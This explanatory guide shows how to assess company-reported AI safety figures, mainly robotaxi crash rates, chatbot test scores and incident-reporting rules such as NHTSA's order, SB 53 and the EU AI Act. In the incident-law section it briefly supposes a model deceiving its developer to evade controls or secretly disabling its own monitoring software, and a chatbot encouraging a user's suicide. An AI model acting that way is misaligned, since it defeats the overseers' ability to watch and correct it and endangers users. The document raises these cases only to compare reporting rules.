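# Evaluating company-reported safety and adoption metrics for AI systems

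## What a company's safety or adoption figure consists of

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish figures about how safe those systems are and how many people use them. Some are incident rates, such as the crashes per million miles reported by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Chatbot developers publish test scores, usually in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes how the developer tested it. Other common figures are counts of users or customers, and survey results on how far customers trust a product.

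People outside the company act on these numbers. A hospital choosing a chatbot looks at test scores, an investor looks at user counts, and a city official deciding whether to welcome driverless taxis looks at crash rates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, adds insurers to the list. Some insurers exclude AI-related harm from their policies altogether, partly because they have little reliable data on the risks.

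A company can mislead all of these people without publishing a wrong number. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) describes developers who disclose only favorable metrics or run their tests on examples that do not resemble real use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses "safetywashing", which means creating an appearance of safety through disclosures and formal metrics that make little difference to actual safety. Companies can do this without bad faith. Brundage and colleagues point to launch deadlines, which pressure safety staff to narrow their checks or sign off early, and to groupthink in close-knit teams. People who believe in their product will also tend to see the flattering comparison as the natural one.

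### Five questions to ask of a figure

A reader can take any of these figures apart by asking:

1. What did the company count?
2. Over how much use?
3. Compared with what?
4. Among whom, and when?
5. Who could check?

In an invented example, a chatbot firm announces that harmful replies have fallen 80%, from 50 to 10 per 1,000 test prompts, and its arithmetic is correct. A prompt is the text that a user or tester sends to the chatbot.

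Counting incidents requires a rule for which events are harms or failures, and for these figures the company writes the rule itself. The company must decide, for example, whether a reply is harmful if it gives dangerous advice with a warning attached, or if it translates an insult that somebody else wrote. Translation affected a score in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which reports that the new model scored 0.868 on avoiding hateful content, against 0.943 for the previous model. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. Under a better rule, the same replies would have received a different score.

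An incident count also needs a measure of exposure, which is the amount of use in which incidents could have happened, such as miles, conversations or weeks of use by one person. Dividing incidents by exposure gives a rate. When NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, first released crash counts for automated vehicles, it warned that it had not adjusted them for the number of vehicles or the miles driven, because manufacturers held that information. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, counts crashes from 2021 to 2024 that were serious enough for a police report. It lists 50 involving vehicles of the robotaxi company Cruise and 10 involving those of its rival Zoox. It gives no rate for either company because neither had made its mileage available, so readers can't tell whether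 Zoox's cars drove more safely or just drove less.

The next component is the benchmark, the rate with which a company compares its own, such as the crash rate of human drivers on the same roads. (AI developers also use the word for a set of test questions, but "test set" is clearer.) Waymo describes a comparison of crash rates as "4 simple counts", namely crashes and miles for the automated cars and for the benchmark, and adds that many decisions behind those counts can affect the result. The invented firm's benchmark is its own earlier model, which is reasonable if both models faced equally hard prompts and the same grading. These conditions often don't hold from one publication to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions against directly comparing its scores with those in older cards, because policies, graders and datasets change.

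Even a well-measured benchmark can be the wrong comparison if there is a confounder, which is a difference between the compared groups, other than the AI system, that also affects the outcome. For example, cars that go out only on dry days will crash less than the average car, whether a person or an AI system is driving. *How to Ask the Right Question and Find the Right Answer*, a guide for kidney-transplant researchers, describes the resulting mistake as setting out to measure the effect of one thing and measuring, at least in part, the effect of another.

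With cars, it also matters who is driving. In driver assistance, Level 2 on the scale set by the engineering body SAE International, the system steers and brakes while a human watches the road and stays ready to take over. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* describes the human as "fully responsible" for driving. In driverless operation, Level 4, the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a limited service area, and needs no human driver.

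The question "among whom, and when?" is about selection effects, which are distortions that arise because the cases, users or results counted are not typical of all of them. Surveys are especially prone to these effects. *Surveys in clinical research* lists several causes: the list of people to ask may miss part of the population, the participants may be volunteers, and those who decline may differ from those who answer. A company that asks its current subscribers whether they trust its chatbot gets no answers from the people who cancelled.

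The invented firm has the same problem, because somebody chose its 1,000 prompts. Suppose that 40 of the 50 harmful replies came from one trick, in which the tester asks the chatbot to play a villain. The firm trains the new model to resist the trick, and the total falls from 50 to 10. Suppose also that ordinary users try this trick once in 100,000 requests, and that most of the harmful replies they receive are bad medical advice, which the training did not reduce. The rate of harmful replies in ordinary use would then barely change. The announcement would read the same if that rate had fallen by 80%, so a reader cannot tell which happened.

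A model can do much better or worse on a test than in ordinary use. On prompts OpenAI had picked for their difficulty, GPT-5.5 broke the harassment policy about 18% of the time. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's turns in ordinary traffic would potentially break the same policy, a rate roughly 300 times lower. OpenAI calls the second estimate experimental, but it published both and warned that error rates on the hard prompts are "not representative of average production traffic". Readers can judge the model much better with both figures than with the test score alone.

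The date of a figure also matters, because companies keep changing their products after testing them. Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

Independent verification means that someone the company does not control checks a claim, with enough access to find out if it is false. Brundage and colleagues observe that a company's own staff have the access but also a conflict of interest, while outsiders may have no conflict but often lack the access. Public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test or show whether the company softened or withheld bad results. An outsider checking the invented firm's claim about its test would need at least the prompts, both sets of replies and the grading rule. To find out whether harmful replies had become rarer in ordinary use, the outsider would also need a sample of real conversations,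 which are private.

### Relative and absolute change

The invented firm's 80% is a relative change, meaning the fall as a share of the starting rate. The absolute change is the difference between the two rates, 40 per 1,000 prompts, or 4 percentage points. The same relative change can correspond to very different absolute changes. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool*, a paper on teaching this distinction, compares a risk that falls from 10% to 5% with one that falls from 2% to 1%. Both are 50% reductions, but the first spares five people in 100 and the second spares one. If the chatbot had started at 5 harmful replies per 100,000 prompts, an 80% fall would prevent only four per 100,000.

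Relative figures tend to impress people more than absolute ones. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 94% of doctors agreed that a drug was effective when they saw its benefit in relative terms. Only 68% agreed when they saw the same benefit as a drop of 2 percentage points.

Farmer and colleagues also ran an experiment on the BBC's news website, using a story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some readers read that eating mushrooms more often was associated with a 50% lower risk. Others read that the risk was 9 in 100 rather than 19 in 100. When readers of the 50% version guessed the actual risks, their median guesses were 9 and 17 in 100, surprisingly close to the true figures. But individual guesses were much less accurate, with a median error of 11 percentage points for the higher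 risk, while readers of the other version typically remembered that risk exactly. Farmer and colleagues found no sign that the absolute numbers made the story duller or harder to follow, so simplicity is a weak reason for a company to give only the percentage.

Reporting miles per crash instead of crashes per mile causes a related confusion. Suppose one automated car travels 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another travels 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Each beats its benchmark by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer. Waymo takes this example from a published checklist of good practice for crash studies, which recommends crashes per mile for this reason.

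The number of incidents can also rise while the rate falls. Suppose the invented firm's improvement did hold in ordinary use, so that harmful replies fell from 50 to 10 per 1,000, while use grew from 1 million replies a week to 6 million. Harmful replies would then rise from 50,000 a week to 60,000, an increase of 20%. In general, multiplying the share of the rate that remains by the growth in use gives the new total as a multiple of the old one, here 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. After an 80% fall in the rate, the total rises if use grows more than fivefold.

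The rate is more useful to someone about to send the chatbot a question, and it has improved a great deal, but a health service that has to deal with the consequences needs the total. The total can rise simply because a product is popular. The extra 10,000 harmful replies a week would not make the new model worse than the old one, and overall harm might even have gone down if the new users had previously relied on something more dangerous.

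### Chance error and bias

If the invented firm reran its test with 1,000 new prompts of the same kind, it probably wouldn't get exactly 10 harmful replies; it might get 7 or 14. This is chance error, and it shrinks as the sample grows. It is usually expressed as a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For 10 harmful replies in 1,000, the interval runs from about 5 to 18 per 1,000, and for the earlier 50, from about 37 to 65. The two ranges are far apart, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the fall. The new rate is still quite uncertain, though, since the top of its range is almost four times the bottom.

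*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, explains that the 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes how often the method produces an interval containing the true value over very many studies, and then only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. Any one interval either contains the true value or does not, so an interval of 5 to 18 does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies in that range. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that misunderstandings of this sort are widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

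The condition about assumptions matters most for company figures, because a confidence interval covers only chance. Bias is error that pushes a result in a particular direction for reasons other than chance. Confounders, selection effects and faulty measurements all cause it. According to *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, which the European Food Safety Authority uses in its assessments, such error would remain "even in an infinitely large study".

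*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, a paper on monitoring the safety of medical products, simulates a treatment that has no effect on the outcome. In the simulation, a background trait affects both who gets the treatment and who has the bad outcome. Each step up in the trait raises the chance of treatment by 10 percentage points, from an average of 30%, and the chance of the bad outcome by 1 point, from an average of 3%. With those numbers, the treated group has the bad outcome about 17% more often than the untreated group, purely because of the trait. As the simulated sample grew, the confidence interval narrowed around this false excess instead of around zero.

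The invented firm could be falsely reassured in the same way if it ran a million test prompts instead of a thousand. If 1% of the replies were again harmful, the interval would shrink to between 9.8 and 10.2 per 1,000. The firm would have a very precise estimate of the rate of harmful replies to the kind of prompt it chose to test, but the rate in ordinary use would be as uncertain as before.

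## What counts as an incident, and who must report it

The counting rule can greatly change an incident total. Tesla reported 17 crashes of its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, between July 2025 and March 2026, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* lists each one. In six, another road user hit a stationary Tesla, so a rule that excludes such crashes gives 11. In two, a remote operator had taken over the driving, so counting only crashes with the automated system driving gives 15. Counting only crashes that injured someone gives two, and counting only those that led to hospital treatment gives one.

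### The US crash-reporting order

For most AI products, the company picks the rule. Cars in the US are an exception, because since 2021 NHTSA has decided which crashes companies must report. The current version of its rule, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. A crash is reportable if it meets four conditions:

1. One of the 106 companies named in the order made the vehicle or its automation, or was operating the vehicle.
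2. The vehicle hit someone or something on a public road, or contributed to another vehicle's doing so, and there was damage or injury, or somebody alleges that there was.
3. The automated system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. A failed attempt to switch it on also counts.
4. The crash was serious enough, by a standard that is stricter for driverless systems than for driver assistance.

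The 30-second window catches crashes in which the driver grabs the wheel, or the system hands back control, just before the impact.

For both kinds of system, companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For driverless systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes after which a vehicle needs towing, and companies must report many minor crashes by the middle of the following month. The reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't confirmed the facts.

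Before the 2025 amendment took effect in June, companies had to report every driverless crash, however slight the damage. Now they must report a crash that damages only property only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the driverless car was the sole vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. For example, if a van rolls into a stationary robotaxi and does $300 of damage, the robotaxi company no longer has to report it, though it still would if the robotaxi had rolled into the van.

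NHTSA made the change because minor crashes rarely helped its investigations. The old rule did cover many of them. IIHS judged that only 22% of 736 driverless-system crashes reported from 2021 to 2024 were serious enough for a typical driver to report to the police. Because of the change, a drop in a company's reported crashes after mid-2025 doesn't necessarily mean the company became safer. The amendment also gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and it no longer requires them to report driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was a tow.

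The rule also distorts comparisons between the two kinds of system. In its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), NHTSA expects about 5,425 driverless crash reports a year and 3,704 for driver assistance, although millions of cars have driver assistance and driverless fleets are tiny. Nearly half of the driverless reports, 2,615, would be for minor crashes of a kind that makers of driver assistance never have to report.

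Under-reporting, the share of real incidents missing from the data, also differs between driverless cars and cars with driver assistance. Driverless cars usually record their crashes in detail, but most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and the manufacturer may never hear of a crash. NHTSA warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that a carmaker whose vehicles automatically send back data may report more crashes than its rivals simply because it learns of more.

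This matters for Tesla, which accounts for roughly 85% of all driver-assistance reports, according to Lambert's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026). Good data links could explain part of that share, and so could heavy use, since Lambert believes Tesla owners drive more miles with driver assistance than any other carmaker's customers. Researchers can't use the public data to separate either explanation from a worse crash rate.

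### What the order leaves out

The order does not require companies to report mileage or fleet size, so on its own it yields counts but no rates. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla's record month* that Tesla's driver-assistance crashes reached a monthly record of 236 in July 2026, four of them fatal. Heavier use alone might explain that record. Electrek (2026) notes that it is also impossible to calculate a rate for the three robotaxi crashes that happened under remote control, because Tesla does not disclose how often remote operators step in.

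The order also covers only crashes. If a driverless car blocks an ambulance, passes a school bus with its stop sign out, or narrowly misses a child, the company doesn't have to report it unless there was an impact. Authorities have learned of such failures in other ways. In the fall of 2025, the Austin school district used cameras on its buses to document at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing them. In September 2026, a member of the public petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla robotaxis for speeding in school zones, with links to three videos. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the case, lists no crashes. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the federal transport department has urged developers to fix cars that get in the way of police, fire trucks and ambulances, but the order still doesn't require companies to report these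 events.

### Early warning or scorecard

NHTSA could have closed these gaps in the spring of 2026, when it asked for public comments on renewing the order. Most commenters, including the product-testing organization Consumer Reports (2026), supported a three-year renewal, but many also wanted changes. NHTSA kept the order as it was in its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published that May. It called the order "an early-warning mechanism" for safety defects and said it was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. It argued that requiring companies to report mileage and near misses would add to their reporting burden, and that independent verification would delay reports it wants while the evidence is fresh. NHTSA can demand mileage from a company it is investigating.

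Three weeks later, in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal replied that this description "confirms the problem". They were responding to a Reuters investigation that found Tesla had exaggerated the safety of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system despite its name. The senators object that companies promote their cars with safety statistics while the regulator lacks the data to check them. They want companies to report mileage, fleet size, road type, incidents that involve no crash, and the data and methods behind any public safety claim. They also asked whether NHTSA had ever evaluated Tesla's claims, including its practice of counting a crash only if FSD was on within the five seconds before it.

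I would not call either side wrong about what the order does. An agency looking for defects can act on a single alarming report and may not need an incident rate, but a buyer needs one to judge the claim that a car is ten times safer than a human driver.

NHTSA's argument about burden is weak for driverless fleets, whose operators already log their miles. If each of the 106 companies spent an hour a month reporting its total miles, that would add 1,272 hours a year, or about 7% of the 19,208 hours NHTSA estimates for the program. The argument is stronger for driver assistance, because many cars keep poor records of when the system was on.

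*US senators ask for review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data* (Kirkham, 2026) reports that NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter and that Tesla did not respond to requests for comment. The senators asked for answers by July 6, but NHTSA does not appear to have published any. The agency plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which would reopen the question of what companies must report. A regulatory agenda published by OMB, the White House budget office, lists a separate plan for NHTSA to identify metrics for tracking the safety of driverless cars.

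### Tesla's redactions

The public sees less of each report than NHTSA does, because a company may claim three items as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. Lambert found that Tesla redacts the narrative in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped from the public federal data.

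The senators asked why NHTSA lets Tesla redact "all details" of its crashes, which is somewhat overstated, since the city, the month and the speed before the crash remain public. Tesla had also removed the redactions from all 17 of its robotaxi narratives the month before. It had earlier argued that disclosure would harm it financially, because competitors could use the information to judge its progress. The narratives mostly helped Tesla by showing how often other drivers were at fault, although they also revealed the first two remote-operator crashes.

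Federal records on driver assistance were still redacted in November, according to *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026). In its May notice, NHTSA responded to similar complaints by saying that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information and that it would keep reviewing what companies had marked as confidential. NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether the information is confidential, so the agency could reject Tesla's confidentiality claims if they lack merit.

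### The Cruise case

A company can redact facts from the public version of a report, but it can also leave them out of the report to the regulator. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over with her trapped underneath.

Cruise's written report to NHTSA the next day described the collision but omitted the dragging. Its follow-up report ten days later also omitted the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it a video ending at the first stop, and that it learned of the later movement from another government agency. Cruise disputed this. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that employees had meant to rely on the full video to inform officials in meetings, sometimes over a faulty internet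 connection, and had not pointed out the dragging.

The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and NHTSA also required it to report its fleet size and mileage. That November Cruise admitted to the US Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

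Cruise reported the crash, so a regulator that only counted incidents would have had the right number. But the regulator lacked the most important fact about how the car behaved, and the best evidence of that was in Cruise's own video and vehicle logs. NHTSA says it cross-checks companies' reports against police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. Those sources are useful for finding crashes that a company failed to report, but they often can't show what an automated system did from one second to the next.

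### Incident rules for general AI systems

No rule like the crash-reporting order covers everyday chatbot failures. The main laws on advanced general AI systems cover much rarer and more serious events, and their definitions of those events differ.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Part of its definition of an incident depends on "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model will contribute to a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and amendments have brought it close to California's law. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance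 that most leading developers have signed, specifies how many days developers have.

| Law | What counts as an incident | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from losing control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model); harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymized annual summaries, starting in January 2027 |
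| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | Nothing yet, as the law is not in force |
| EU AI Act and Code | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest | No general duty to publish reports |

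Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, and the user does. The EU rules would require the developer to report the death if the model led to it, even indirectly. California's SB 53 probably would not, because a single death like this involves neither a catastrophic risk nor a loss of control as the law defines them. Suppose instead that a model secretly disables the software monitoring it inside the company, and nobody is hurt. SB 53 could count that as an incident, while the EU rules might not unless it was also a cybersecurity breach. A developer could therefore truthfully report no incidents under one set of rules and several under the other.

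The EU AI Act has separate incident rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the main obligations for those systems until at least December 2027.

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and large developers may not misstate how far they comply with their own published safety frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework called for, which OpenAI denied. The group could make that accusation because both the framework and the model's system card were public. The ban does not cover most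 of the figures that companies advertise, such as user numbers, customer satisfaction or ordinary error rates.

None of these laws appears to have produced an official count of incidents so far. California exempts individual reports from its public-records law, so outsiders will see only the state's summaries. They won't be able to calculate incident rates from those summaries, because developers don't have to report how much people used the models.

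### Databases built from press reports

Without official counts, people often use the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. It collects events, mostly from news coverage, in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did, and groups the articles about each event into one entry. An entry can help developers decide what to test by showing that a type of failure has already happened.

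The number of entries in the database is a poor measure of how often failures happen, because it depends on what journalists notice. Suppose AI systems cause 100,000 harmful events every year, and the share reaching the press rises from one in 1,000 in the first year to three in 1,000 in the second as the subject becomes fashionable. The database would gain 100 entries in the first year and 300 in the second, even though the number of harmful events stayed the same. Entries can also differ greatly in scale, from a single wrongful arrest to a fault that affected thousands of people. The database has no measure of exposure, so even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate.

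Press reports can also miss AI's role in events they do cover. Lambert has been matching Tesla's redacted federal reports to fatal crashes by place, time and vehicle. Local news outlets had covered those crashes as ordinary accidents, so anyone compiling a database from their stories would have had no reason to include the crashes.

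## Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Working out a fair crash rate for human drivers takes much more effort than counting a robotaxi's crashes. Waymo is the best case to study because, unlike most of its rivals, it publishes its mileage. On its data hub, Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, counting injuries to anyone inside or outside the Waymo car. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77, which makes its rate 82% lower.

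Waymo's rate of 0.67 crashes per million miles comes almost directly from a count of about 182 crashes over 271.3 million miles. The human rate of 3.77 depends on choices about places, roads and driving conditions. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a paper on measuring AI systems in use, warns that the comparison is only as valid as those choices.

### How Waymo builds its benchmark

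Waymo estimates the crash rate of human drivers from state records of crashes reported to police and official estimates of miles driven. *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, applied this approach to the areas where robotaxis operate. Waymo uses data only from the counties it serves. It includes only passenger vehicles, because it runs no trucks or buses, and only surface streets, because it has driven few freeway miles so far. Each exclusion has to apply to both crashes and miles. If Waymo removed the freeway crashes but left in the freeway miles, the human rate would come out too low.

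The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles, which is how a robotaxi company measures its own rate. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate with the 1.9 figure would understate human drivers' crash rate by over 40%. To match the police data, Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car and crashes in which its car was legally parked.

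Some streets are riskier than others, so Waymo reweights the human benchmark by where its cars drive. It divides the map into small cells and weights each cell's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. In a hypothetical city, people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. They do 20% of their driving downtown, so the citywide rate is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. A robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, and human drivers with the same mix would have a rate of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. If the fleet's rate is 3.5, it is 25% higher than the citywide benchmark but 27% lower than the reweighted one. The reweighted benchmark is fairer because it compares the fleet with people driving on the same streets.

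Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day by reweighting because the human mileage data are annual averages.

San Francisco strongly influences the human benchmark of 3.77, which is an average of five city benchmarks weighted by Waymo's miles in each. The city accounts for 30% of the miles, but because its own benchmark is 6.71, it accounts for 54% of the crashes predicted by the overall benchmark. In the other four cities combined, Waymo's rate is about 73% below the human rate.

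City benchmarks can also change between updates. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco was 7.91 in an earlier edition of its data hub. New crash data or a shift in Waymo's driving toward quieter districts could have lowered it since then. Waymo publishes notes on its changes of method, which are worth checking before inferring a trend from two editions of the hub.

### Crashes that people don't report

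The last adjustment is for crashes that human drivers never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes and about 60% of property-damage crashes go unreported. Robotaxi companies probably miss very few crashes, because their cars have sensors and the companies have reporting duties.

If police hear of only 68 injury crashes in every 100, the true number is the police count divided by 0.68, which is 47% higher. Waymo makes this correction to its injury benchmark. Undoing it gives 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and Waymo's 0.67 is about 74% below that. This one choice therefore accounts for 8 of the 82 percentage points. It has more effect in cities where Waymo's lead is smaller:

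| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Reduction without the 32% allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 58% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 85% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 49% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 76% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 81% |
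| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 74% |

Some allowance for unreported crashes is clearly right, because leaving it out means assuming that people report every injury crash. Its size is less certain, because the 32% is a national estimate based on police data, insurance data and a phone survey. Waymo acknowledges that the estimate has no simple confidence interval and may not fit every city.

Waymo makes no allowance for unreported crashes when it compares crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. Its rate for these crashes is still 82% lower than that of human drivers, at 0.29 per million miles against 1.61, and the true gap is wider if people fail to report some of them. The large reduction in injury crashes is therefore unlikely to come from the allowance. Without the allowance and excluding San Francisco, the reduction would still be about 60%.

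Waymo is less careful in its publicity than on its data hub. Waymo (2026) announced that the data are "unequivocal" and that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. The hub's 841 is an estimate of injury crashes avoided, rather than people, and it includes the allowance. Without the allowance, the estimate would be about 510, so "at least" is too strong.

### The RAVE checklist

In January 2024, specialists from industry, insurance and universities met in Washington, DC, to discuss how to compare driverless cars with human drivers properly. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) turned the discussion into fifteen recommendations. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, meaning a study of past crashes rather than a forecast.

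Much of the checklist is about making the two sets of data comparable. A researcher has to find out how each source defines a crash, then trim or adjust the data until the definitions roughly agree. Even a measure that looks objective, such as the number of crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, can mislead, because a robotaxi may need a tow after a light knock disables a sensor, while a person would have driven home from the same collision.

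Under the checklist, researchers who can't tell which of two methods is more accurate should show the results of both, or choose the one that makes the automated car look worse. A reader can then treat the result as a minimum. Researchers should also report uncertainty, describe the human and automated groups side by side so that differences are visible, and explain their method in enough detail for someone with the same data to reproduce the answer. They should name the company, dates and places studied, and say whether a human was supervising. They should also be cautious about inferring severe crashes from minor ones, since the two often have different causes.

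A study can follow all fifteen of the checklist's recommendations and still be biased, because some of the necessary data are missing, such as how many miles people drive at each hour of the day. Nobody enforces the checklist, and Waymo assessed its own work against it.

Its authors include employees of Waymo, Cruise, the reinsurer Swiss Re and IIHS. IIHS's *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024) names two of them, Eric Teoh and David Kidd, who later wrote the institute's study of Waymo. The shared method makes the studies easier to compare, but any gap in it could affect all of them.

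### The insurers' institute recounts the crashes

That study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026), started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA about Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates. For example, Cruise and its owner, General Motors, each reported every Cruise crash, and companies often sent updates. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped 239 in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or there was no real crash, as when a parking-gate arm came down on a car. They also dropped two with no usable description, leaving 736.

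The three researchers read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and well-known brand. At least two had to agree, and they discussed the crashes on which no two did until they settled on an answer. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79. To be cautious, they counted both groups, which make up 22% of the 736 crashes.

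Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles in that mode, so the rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, again excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

The sorting made a large difference because many of the collisions that robotaxi companies report are barely noticeable. On its data hub, which covers a longer period, Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Before the sorting, the sample contained 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, or 7.4 per million miles. Comparing that figure with the 4.06 for human drivers would suggest that Waymo crashed 83% more often than people do.

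The result depends heavily on how the crashes are sorted. Only 25 of the 64 Waymo crashes were a clear yes. Counting those alone would give 0.50 crashes per million miles, a reduction of 88%.

Teoh and colleagues also checked their judgments against mentions of police involvement in the federal data. They found such mentions for 68% of the crashes they had marked yes, 42% of the maybes and 16% of those they had set aside. They take this as a sign that their count was, if anything, too high. But it could also have been too low, because 16% of the 577 crashes they set aside is about 92. Including those, around 180 crashes had some police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. Police may have attended some of the 92 only because a robotaxi was involved. If Waymo's driverless crashes were undercounted in the same proportion, its reduction would be 64% instead of 68%, so the finding would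 still hold.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is uninformative because it is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one crash, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

San Francisco had 25 Waymo crashes, so chance is less of a problem there, but the human benchmark is more doubtful. Waymo drove mostly within the city, whereas the human data cover the whole urbanized area, including Oakland. The estimate of human driving in that area also jumped from 8.2 billion miles in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024, which the researchers suspect may be a data error.

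The institute's human benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco is 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's is 6.71, or 4.56 without the allowance for unreported crashes. Differences in dates and vehicle types may explain a little of the gap, but the main reason is probably that Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense streets its cars use most. The 35% figure therefore probably understates Waymo's advantage on those streets. Waymo's own figure of a 90% reduction for the city depends heavily on the reweighting being right.

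### Why 68% and 82% can both be right

The institute and Waymo measured different things:

| | Waymo's data hub | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes counted | Any reported injury | Serious enough for a person to report to police |
| Period | Through June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Human drivers | Same counties, weighted by where Waymo drives | Whole urbanized areas |
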